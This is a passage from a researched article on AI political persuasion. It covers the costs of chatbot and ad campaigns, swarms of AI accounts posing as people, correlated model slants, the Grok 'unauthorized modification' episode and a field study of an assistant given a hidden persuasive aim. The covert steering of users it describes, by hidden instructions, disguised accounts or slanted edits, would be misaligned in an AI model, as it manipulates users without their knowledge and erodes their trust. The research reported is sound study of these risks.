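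The newer chatbots were therefore about 1.5 to 2.3 times as persuasive as the advertisements. They also wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, more than twice as many as the chatbots in the 2025 study, which may explain some of the improvement.

### The price of a persuaded voter

To compare the two methods outside an experiment, Chen and colleagues divided the cost of reaching each person by the effect on that person:

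cost per persuaded voter = cost per exposure ÷ effect per exposure

For advertisements, they considered YouTube videos that viewers cannot skip. Google gives the price as $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, but political professionals said the true cost during the 2024 election was about $50. The researchers used the $50 figure, or 5 cents per view.

The effect was harder to estimate. In the tuition experiment, the video still raised support for the policy by about 5 percentage points at the follow-up. The researchers had told participants to pay close attention, however, and someone waiting for a YouTube video to start may be looking at something else. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an experimental effect would survive in real life. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. The researchers chose the lowest answer, partly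 because experts tend to be overconfident when they estimate persuasiveness. This reduced the 5-point effect to 0.05 points, or one additional supporter for every 2,000 people who saw the advertisement:

$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

The main problem with chatbots was getting people to start a conversation. The researchers tried recruiting people through advertisements on Meta's platforms and worked out the cost of using Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. They assumed each conversation would have the full 5-point effect.

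| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| A Meta advertisement with no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| A Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participation through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The unpaid campaign cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. Running the language model cost about 5 cents per conversation, so nearly all the money went on finding people. The figures also count anyone who typed at least one message. In the paid campaign, 102 people did, but only 73 typed a second. If only those 73 count, the cost per persuaded voter rises from $53 to about $73.

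The study appeared in the Journal of Experimental Political Science in 2026. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the published range as $48 to $75, almost the same as in the 2025 preprint.

Although conversations looked cheaper, Chen and colleagues concluded that advertisements were much easier to scale. A month of YouTube advertising could reach an estimated 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes. Recruiting all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active users in the United States would gain only about 5,500. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid advertisement on Meta, 73 had a conversation of at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans, roughly half of all adults, would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

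The gap between YouTube and Meta is smaller than this conclusion suggests. The Meta estimate is larger, but it requires three times as many people to see the advertisement. For every 1,000 viewers, the YouTube video gains 0.5 votes and the invitation to chat gains about 0.44. Chen and colleagues warn that 57,000 may be too high, because a university placed the Meta advertisements and people tend to respond more readily to universities. Even so, their case that chatbots scale badly depends heavily on the assumption that advertisements lose 99% of their effect outside an experiment while conversations lose none. If it is wrong in the way most of the experts expected, advertisements scale far better than the study estimated.

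### What happens when the assumptions change

At 5 cents per view and a 5-point experimental effect, the cost per voter persuaded by advertisements is $1 divided by the share of the effect that survives. That is $100 if 1% survives and $50, about the same as the cheapest conversation, if 2% survives. Conversations are therefore not cheaper if advertisements keep more than about 2% of their effect, and the median expert expected them to keep 14%.

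The table below is a stress test of the study's sums, not a set of estimates of what a real campaign would pay.

| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Advertisements, per persuaded voter | Conversations, per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for conversations (the study's assumption) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for advertisements, 100% for conversations | $7 | $48 to $74 |
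| 14% for both | $7 | $341 to $526 |
| 1% for advertisements, 14% for conversations | $100 | $341 to $526 |

There are also good reasons to lower the estimated effect of conversations. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people from Prolific were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than those from Meta. Hedrih adds that people might be more skeptical of an AI outside a scientific study. But 14% may be too harsh, because the experts were answering a question about YouTube advertisements, and someone typing replies to a chatbot must be paying at least some attention.

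When both methods lose the same share of their effect, the loss doesn't change the comparison, but the difference in the price of reaching someone remains. A conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as a view, so it would have to be that many times as persuasive to be equally good value. The newer chatbots are about twice as persuasive as advertisements. This is Tappin's argument expressed in dollars, that a large improvement in persuasiveness does little to offset a much larger difference in the cost of exposure.

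The $7 figure is probably too low for an actual election. Hewitt and colleagues' simulations used an estimate from earlier research that television advertising costs about $200 per net vote. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because agreeing with a tuition policy is easier than switching candidates. Still, the $200 estimate suggests that the researchers were right to cut the effect of advertisements severely. At $200 per vote for advertisements, conversations would be cheaper if they kept more than about a quarter to a third of their experimental effect. At the prices Google gives, however, advertisements would cost only $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even after the 99% cut.

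So the study does not establish which method is cheaper, but it does show where the money goes. Of the $3.68 that an unpaid conversation cost, $3.63 went on advertising to find someone willing to talk. Without that expense, a conversation would cost 5 cents, the same as a view of a YouTube advertisement, and a chatbot would be better value if it were even slightly more persuasive than the advertisement. Political campaigns that use AI to text voters are trying to cut this expense by contacting people directly, although many of those people may not reply.

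### More propaganda does not always mean more readers

Propagandists can also use AI for ordinary mass persuasion, by having it write more of the articles and posts they already produce. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* suggests that the main risk may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content rather than from how persuasive any single message is.

This concern dates from the time of GPT-3, an early language model, when researchers tested whether its propaganda could persuade people. *The Disinformation Machine*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, argues that the experiment probably understated the danger. Each participant read only one passage, but propaganda works better when it is repeated, and AI can do this at almost no cost. Automated writing also gives propagandists more time for other work, such as creating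 fake social media accounts.

*Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes a PNAS Nexus study of a real Russian-backed propaganda site that had started using generative AI. After adopting AI, the site published considerably more and covered a broader range of subjects. The researchers also ran a survey experiment comparing articles from before and after the change. They found that the AI-assisted articles were just as persuasive and credible, although editors who increase output that quickly would normally expect quality to fall.

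The study measured how much the site published and how readers responded to its articles in a survey, but it didn't measure reach. If a site publishes twice as many articles and the same people read the same number of them, its reach hasn't changed. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that AI is more likely to reinforce people's existing habits than to transform them, because most people will go on reading very little political news however much is available. It also predicts that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve.

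This is a strong objection to treating output as a measure of influence, but publishing more could still increase reach because exposure is so uneven. If one article in a thousand spreads widely, a site that publishes 100 articles has about a 10% chance that at least one will, while a site that publishes 1,000 has about a 63% chance. The second site gains this advantage without writing better articles or knowing which one will spread. The advantage shrinks if every other site also publishes more, since they all compete for the same readers.

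The operators also need a way to get the articles to readers. Search engines and social media platforms can refuse to promote a site, and readers can ignore it. Cheap writing makes the most difference to a group that can already distribute it, such as one with a popular website, a large advertising budget or a network of accounts.

### Swarms of AI accounts

AI may also be able to provide some of that distribution. In Science in 2026, researchers warned about "swarms," large groups of AI-controlled accounts that work together while posing as separate people. Older automated accounts mostly repeated the same message, which made them fairly easy to spot. Each account in a swarm could have a consistent personality, join existing online communities and adjust what it writes based on how people respond.

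A swarm would combine one-to-one persuasion with mass reach. Suppose someone posts in a neighborhood group that a proposed housing development will increase traffic. One account could answer that worry, while others agreed with the answer and described similar experiences. Everyone else in the group would see what looked like several neighbors agreeing.

This would avoid much of the expense that Chen and colleagues ran into, because the accounts would post where people were already talking. Nobody would have to click on an advertisement and agree to debate a chatbot. The operator would still have to create convincing accounts and keep the platforms from removing them, which might be expensive. Readers could also scroll past, so a public reply might have a much smaller effect than a nine-minute conversation with a paid participant.

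The apparent agreement could itself persuade people. People often judge how acceptable an opinion is by how many others seem to hold it, and a swarm could make a rare opinion look common. Experiments with a single chatbot and a single participant cannot measure this effect. The Science article is a warning about what such systems could do, so it does not establish how many people a swarm would reach or how far their views would move. Chen, Kalla and Le suggest that flooding social media with AI content might have similar effects to conversation on a much larger scale, but they did not test this.

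### Small effects and close elections

All of these arguments assume that the effect per exposure is greater than zero. If it is zero, the total effect is also zero, however many people are reached. In American general elections, the effect may be close to zero. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero. Field experiments take place during real campaigns, so they include the inattention and competing messages that paid surveys leave out.

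They found exceptions. Campaigns sometimes persuaded voters by contacting them long before election day, but the effect faded before people voted. Persuasion also seemed possible when a candidate had taken an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked very hard to find voters who might care about it. Ballot measures and primaries were also exceptions, because voters could not simply rely on their party.

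This finding weakens the view that reach decides the harm, but it weakens the view that private conversation is the greater danger at least as much. Many of the experiments tested canvassing and phone calls, where a person could listen and respond. All nine of Kalla and Broockman's own experiments involved personal contact. If a doorstep conversation cannot change how people vote in a general election, a conversation with a chatbot may not either, although recent models have outperformed professional canvassers in text.

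The usual reply is that an effect can be too small to measure and still large enough to matter. A simple experiment comparing two equal groups of voters would need about 30 million participants to reliably detect the 0.05-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed for advertisements. Researchers can reduce that number by using what they already know about each voter, but it would still far exceed the size of any ordinary field experiment. An average of zero across 49 experiments therefore rules out large effects but not tiny ones.

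Tiny effects could decide a close election. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes. At Hewitt and colleagues' figure of $200 per net vote, $5 million of advertising would gain a campaign about 25,000 votes. An advertisement 50% more persuasive than average would gain 37,500, and one 50% less persuasive would gain 12,500. The difference is about twice Biden's margin in Georgia. In Hewitt and colleagues' own simulations, the choice between an above-average and a below-average advertisement could also easily determine the outcome of a close election.

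These sums hold only if each additional dollar buys as many votes as the one before, which becomes less likely as a campaign reaches the same people repeatedly. Most of the 21,000 votes that a national YouTube campaign might gain would also come from states where the result was not in doubt, so they would not change the outcome.

In most elections both sides advertise heavily, and each wins back much of what the other gains, so even advertisements that persuade voters may barely change the result. A persuader with a large audience and no effective opposition is in a much stronger position. Campaigns rarely have that advantage when they advertise, because rivals can see their advertisements and buy their own.

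## The view that a widely used chatbot is a mass medium made of private conversations

A company with a popular chatbot has a large audience, and its rivals cannot see most of what the chatbot tells that audience. The company also avoids the main cost of a chatbot campaign, which is finding people willing to talk, because its users start the conversations. The third view starts from these points and holds that the number of people one controller can steer matters much more than whether it steers them through one broadcast or ten million separate chats.

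Suppose a provider quietly instructed its chatbot to speak well of nuclear power. A student might get a slightly favorable paragraph in a physics essay, while a homeowner comparing electricity prices would get the same slant in different words. Neither would have reason to connect the two answers. Together, the conversations would work much like a newspaper with a strong editorial line, except that each reader would see different text.

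### Grok in May 2025

The clearest documented case involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of Musk's social network X can tag Grok's account with a question, and it replies in a post. For several hours on May 14, 2025, it answered unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, one user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary got an explanation of the supposed genocide and an anti-apartheid song. Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with 'white genocide'?* (2025) reports that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got much the same reply when she posted a photo from a dog show and asked, "is this true?"

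Chatbots usually vary their wording and their points. Grok kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had written the response into its instructions. The next day, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI said that there had been an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, the standing instructions that the company adds to every exchange. The change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

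xAI controlled the prompt, so responsibility for the replies rested with xAI, even if an employee had acted without permission. The company said that the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa himself, but xAI's statement did not say who wanted the change or why. Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to raise the subject, which is weak evidence because chatbots often invent explanations for their own behavior.

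The episode shows how much control a provider has, because one edit changed what Grok told many strangers at once, including in replies about baseball and dogs. Nobody measured whether any reader came to believe the claim, so the episode does not show that Grok persuaded anyone. The replies were also public posts, so people could compare them and complain within hours. In private chats, each user would have seen only their own strange answer.

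A provider that wanted to influence opinion would be unlikely to choose such an obvious method. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious example in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They studied "Explain this post," a feature of X in which Grok adds background to other people's posts. They ran the feature's published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts and collected 1,170 claims. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post and only 4% opposed it.

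The researchers removed each of the four guidelines in the instructions in turn. When they removed the one telling Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives," they could no longer detect a bias in either direction. The test covered only abortion, using posts from 2016, but it traced a political leaning to a single guideline that doesn't mention the topic.

### Why shared slants do not cancel out

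Most chatbots probably lean one way or the other on some questions, by accident if not by design. How much this matters for a whole population depends on whether the leanings cancel out. Suppose there are N separate systems with equal numbers of users. Each system shifts its users' average opinion by a random slant, which is as likely to go one way as the other and has a standard deviation of s. If the slants are independent, most of them cancel:

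standard deviation of the average shift = s ÷ √N

If all the systems share one slant, nothing cancels and the standard deviation stays at s. Real systems may fall somewhere in between, with a correlation of r between the slants of any two of them. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, then has two parts. Each of the N systems contributes s², and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of systems contributes r × s². Dividing by N² to get the variance of the average gives:

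variance of the average shift = [N × s² + N(N − 1) × r × s²] ÷ N² = s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

Suppose there are 10,000 systems with 1,000 users each, or 10 million people in all, and s is 2 percentage points of support for some policy. The table gives the typical size (one standard deviation) of the overall shift.

| Correlation between slants (r) | Typical shift, in percentage points | Net number of people shifted | Equivalent number of independent systems |
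|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 20,000 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 63,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 200,000 | 1 |

A correlation of only 0.01 makes the typical shift ten times as large. Adding more systems doesn't eliminate the shift, because only the second term in the formula shrinks as N grows. With a correlation of 0.1, a billion systems would still typically shift opinion by about 0.63 points.

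The typical slant of each system is the same in every row, so an experiment on one chatbot could not tell the rows apart. The calculation also assumes that slants to the left and right are equally likely. If most systems lean the same way for a shared reason, opinion will move in that direction however many systems there are.

### One user each, but the same model underneath

On this view, an AI system with only one user can still carry the risks of a mass medium if it shares a model with many others. Suppose 10,000 people each have their own AI coach, with its own name, personality and memory of its user. If all the coaches run on the same company's model, their slants are not independent, and the company can change all of them by changing that model.

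This may be partly true even when different companies build the coaches. Those companies may start from the same base model, a model that has not yet had the further training that shapes its behavior. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped this further training between models and measured 30 of their cognitive biases. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models further trained on the same data. Two firms could therefore train their coaches on different material and still have similar leanings.

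Base models can also affect chatbots indirectly. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama, Meta's open model, favored words connected with agency, such as those about individual achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about connection with others. A developer who used one of these reward models to train a chatbot with a different base could pass its preferences on to the chatbot.

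Further training also affects a model's leanings. In tests of the open model Olmo 3, *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that the first round roughly doubled the measured amount of bias and later rounds added more. A company that builds on a finished chatbot inherits leanings from both stages of training, while one that starts from the base model and does its own further training is more likely to diverge. All three studies measured leanings in models, not opinions in users, so they do not provide a value for r, though they make a value of zero unlikely.

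### Slanted assistants that were not campaigning

These leanings matter only if they affect people who were not looking for an argument. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested this before most people had used a chatbot. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to favor one side.

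People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue that it was good. Most did not simply accept the assistant's suggestions, and they wrote 63% of their sentences without any help. In a survey afterward, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favorable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one by 0.19.

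Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion" because a model can favor an opinion by making it easier to express, even if nobody planned a campaign. However, they deliberately gave their assistant a strong slant, so the experiment measured what such a tool could do, not what ordinary writing tools were doing.

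Two later experiments with 2,582 people, summarized in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, similarly found that participants' attitudes moved toward the position of a biased autocomplete tool. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. It also raises the possibility that widespread use of one biased model could sway a whole population.

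In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot to talk to. It had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no added slant, and participants weren't told which. In one task, people used it to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They mostly treated it like a search engine, and 81% began by asking what the subject was. Only about 6% asked for its opinion.

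In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four city services and asked the chatbot for feedback. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The slanted chatbots used persuasive techniques similar to the neutral one's but emphasized different considerations, such as security or fairness.

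The neutral chatbot, to which Fisher and colleagues had added no slant, also had an effect. On the two subjects that liberals tend to support, it unexpectedly moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. Removing a company's political instructions would therefore not necessarily leave a chatbot without influence. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) similarly reports that chatbots' ordinary summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade. Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) adds that this could happen even when the summaries were factually accurate.

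Slanted media can influence audiences without openly campaigning. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. In their own experiment, participants made hypothetical decisions a few minutes after a conversation, so the results do not establish that a slanted chatbot would have an effect as large or as lasting.

### When AI rewrites what people post

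A slanted assistant can also affect people who never use it, because they read what its users write. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions both with and without AI help. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write, and the AI's help distorted their impressions of the writers and the writers' views.

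Tsirtsis and colleagues studied what might happen if this occurred throughout a social network. They first asked nine models from five families to improve people's posts, or to draft posts from people's arguments, on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the writer's meaning, but every model introduced slants, for example toward gun control and against atheism.

The researchers then added AI editing to a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread, published by Friedkin and Johnsen in 1990. Everyone has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favor). At each step, people combine the opinion they started with and the opinions they see in other people's posts:

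new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in contacts' edited posts

The number λ measures stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI moves every post part of the way toward a fixed position, ν:

opinion in edited post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

A value of m close to 1 means a light edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and never changes its mind. If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the average opinion eventually moves by:

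final shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

The one-off bias is how far a single round of editing moves the average post. Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40, the AI pulls posts toward 0.70, and m is 0.9. One round of editing moves the average post to 0.43. If λ is 0.2, the average opinion ends up at about 0.486, a shift nearly three times as large, because readers absorb some of the slant, their next posts start from a higher point, and the AI edits those posts too. Stubbornness limits this process, so if λ is 0.5, the final shift is slightly smaller than the one-off bias.

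The researchers also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using edits based on those Gemma had made. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The largest shifts occurred when users started out almost evenly divided and the AI favored the smaller side.

These results come from simulated users, who accepted every edit and learned nothing about abortion from newspapers or events outside the network. Real users might reject edits that changed their meaning, or stop using the tool. LinkedIn offered a feature for improving posts for more than two years but dropped it in 2026. The simulation is still useful because it shows that a bias too small to notice in one post can grow as people respond to one another, an effect that experiments on individual users would miss.

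AI editing could also make opinions more alike without moving the average. In the formula for edited posts, the gap between any two opinions shrinks to m times its original size. With m at 0.9, writers at 0.2 and 0.8 would appear 0.54 apart instead of 0.6. The average would stay the same if the AI pulled opinions toward it.

In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review evidence that language models are making people's writing more uniform. The models favor common patterns, which people then adopt. Sourati and colleagues argue that these patterns mostly reflect English-speaking and better-off populations, so people are not converging on a neutral middle. Much of the evidence concerns style, however, and people can write more alike without agreeing more about politics.

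### Rivals, departures and resistance

Competition might limit a provider's influence. If one company's chatbot leans left and another's leans right, their effects should partly cancel out. Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considers "woke," and chatbots' leanings do sometimes differ. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to edit posts in favor of abortion, while Grok's explanations favored the pro-life side.

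But N in the formula is the number of independent systems, and a market with few large companies has a small N. Four independent providers with equal shares, each with a slant of 2 points, would still typically shift overall opinion by 1 point. If one provider had 60% of users and four others had 10% each, the shift would be about 1.3 points.

Rival companies' models are not fully independent either. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar leanings across model families, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same internet text. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) cite research on 27 models whose answers contained a narrower range of claims than basic web searches did. They argue that a few models could gain the power newspapers and broadcasters once had to decide which subjects people think about. Opposing slants also cancel out only in the national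 average. If liberals use one chatbot and conservatives another, that average could stay the same while the two groups move further apart.

Users can also leave a chatbot that pushes its views on them, which seriously limits obvious persuasion. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that this would invite a backlash from customers. Their own chatbot, which hid its purpose, had very little effect. But users leave over a slant only if they notice it, and in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, most participants did not notice the slant. A provider may therefore have to choose between a small influence it can keep up for a long time and a larger one that drives users away.

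Some people who notice a chatbot's slant keep talking to it and argue back. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a chatbot with a hidden purpose encouraged people to support higher defense spending. Liberals often resisted with antiwar arguments or said the money should go to social welfare. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested whether a warning would make people harder to persuade. Before 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, some read that it was biased. One version of the warning suggested that the bias favored the other party and included a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. People who believed the chatbot was biased were harder to persuade.

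Fisher and colleagues found no such protection. About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognized its bias, but it influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. The warning experiment is better evidence because it assigned warnings at random, whereas people who spot a bias themselves may differ from others in many ways. Fisher and colleagues also had too few participants to rule out a modest benefit. Together, the results suggest that users resist a bias more when someone warns them in advance than when they have to notice it during the conversation.

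### Power for the companies that supply the models

A provider can also influence what other people use its models to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. The more familiar one is that rich campaigns, companies and governments could get better systems than their opponents. The other is that providers would decide which positions their models will argue for, which could concentrate power even if everyone had equal access.

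Tenants and landlords in a referendum on rent control might both pay for the same model, but it might write forceful arguments for one side and only a cautious summary of both positions for the other. The supplier would then have given the first side an advantage, perhaps unintentionally, since a rule written to prevent some other harm could have the same result. Companies write their own rules about political influence.

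Hackenburg and colleagues, however, suggest that cheap, skilled persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with better-funded opponents. In LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views*, the 2025 British study's researchers warn that groups with little computing power could use the training methods they tested to get around the safeguards on commercial models. That would weaken the suppliers' control, but it would help extremists as well as charities.

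A group that trains its own model can decide what the model argues for, although the model may still inherit leanings from the base model. But the group has to find an audience, which the provider of a popular chatbot already has.

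## How much persuasion happens in ordinary use

Popular chatbots have large audiences, but most people use them for help with something other than politics. In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. If the persuasive effects shrink when people choose the subject themselves, private conversation is less dangerous than those experiments suggest, and control of a popular chatbot is less useful to anyone who wants to change opinions.

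In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of how much chatbots persuade people in ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service, gave it a secret political aim and measured what happened over eight weeks.

### An everyday assistant with a hidden aim

The service worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, file uploads, a voice mode and a phone app. The researchers emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used AI could import a summary of their preferences from their old assistant. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would know the assistant before the persuasion began. Average trust in the service rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

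The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. One group of 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. Another 1,422 got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their position on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The remaining 632 used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position. All participants could earn $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

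Velez and colleagues picked basic income partly because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change. American politicians have said little about it, so many people have no firm view. It also comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or automation, and AI companies have a plausible reason to promote it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

The hidden instruction allowed the assistant to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only if a natural opening came up. A second model checked these remarks and cut closing paragraphs that brought the subject in awkwardly.

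The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had even seen basic income mentioned. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to each user's daily news summary and put suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

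The average person in the covert group had about 65 conversations during the eight weeks. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person, and it clearly argued for its assigned side in only about one of those two.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
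| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade," in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The true covert effect could be anywhere from about zero to 0.069 standard deviations. The one-point shift in the vote is not distinguishable from zero, since its plausible range runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment also detected no effect and no clear sign that one was building.

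### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

The covert effect was too small to be explained only by how seldom the assistant brought up basic income. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the assistant argue its side by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the average for the whole group would have been about half of 0.36, or 0.18 standard deviations. The actual average was 0.034.

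The same figures give the effect on the people who actually heard the argument:

effect on those exposed = average effect ÷ increase in exposure = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

Velez and colleagues report an effect of 0.068, less than a fifth of the open conversation's. Rarity therefore roughly halved the effect, and something else reduced it by a further factor of about five.

Users who were predicted to give the assistant more opportunities to persuade them did not change their attitudes more either. The researchers based this prediction on each person's conversations from the first four weeks. The third of users with the most predicted opportunities averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third.

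The most likely explanation is that a passing remark persuades much less than a sustained argument. The most persuasive chatbots in earlier experiments made dozens of factual claims in a few minutes. Someone who asks for help with a budget and gets two sentences about basic income has very little to consider, and may still be thinking about the budget.

Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, while a covert remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. In the 24 hours before that survey, about a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening to mention basic income. Among them, the estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. With a seven-day window, the estimate fell to 0.087. These comparisons are tentative, because people who happened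 to discuss the economy that day may differ from everyone else.

Fading is unlikely to account for the rest of the gap. In the earlier experiments by Hackenburg's and Chen's teams, between 36% and 57% of a conversation's effect remained after about a month. If the open conversation's effect had faded at the same rate, it would have dropped to between 0.13 and 0.21, still roughly two to three times the covert effect of 0.068. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but canceled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

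The models were able to persuade people. Most participants used DeepSeek V3.2, and some chose Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test with paid volunteers, one open conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

Secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle either. In a pilot during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health. For the rest, it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later, and the effect was no longer detectable after about nine weeks. These results are not exactly comparable with those on basic income, because the pilot covered a different subject and compared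 the slanted assistant with a balanced one. Still, they suggest that a hidden slant works much better when the conversation is already about the subject of the slant.

### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say the assistant felt biased and that it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations on each question. Their trust in the service did not fall detectably, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else, though the researchers were paying them to keep talking.

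Velez and colleagues think a provider that secretly argues with its users could hurt its business by driving some of them away. The penalty they measured is small, about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and a company might accept it for a cause it cared about. A bigger persuasive effect would probably bring a bigger penalty. When the researchers gave a model the instructions for open persuasion and had it answer real messages from participants, a program that predicts which answers users will like scored its replies lower than the covert ones.

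### Limits in both directions

Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Few people had firm opinions on the subject, the researchers paid people to have conversations, and they changed the service partway through to create more opportunities for persuasion. Velez and colleagues would expect an even smaller effect on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

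Other features of the study may have caused it to understate what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the model's instruction, which they deliberately kept mild. They did not train the model to be more persuasive, as a provider could, or steer its web searches toward slanted sources, although political groups already try to influence the pages that chatbots draw on. Participants had used the service for only about four weeks before the persuasion began, and they knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasive material.

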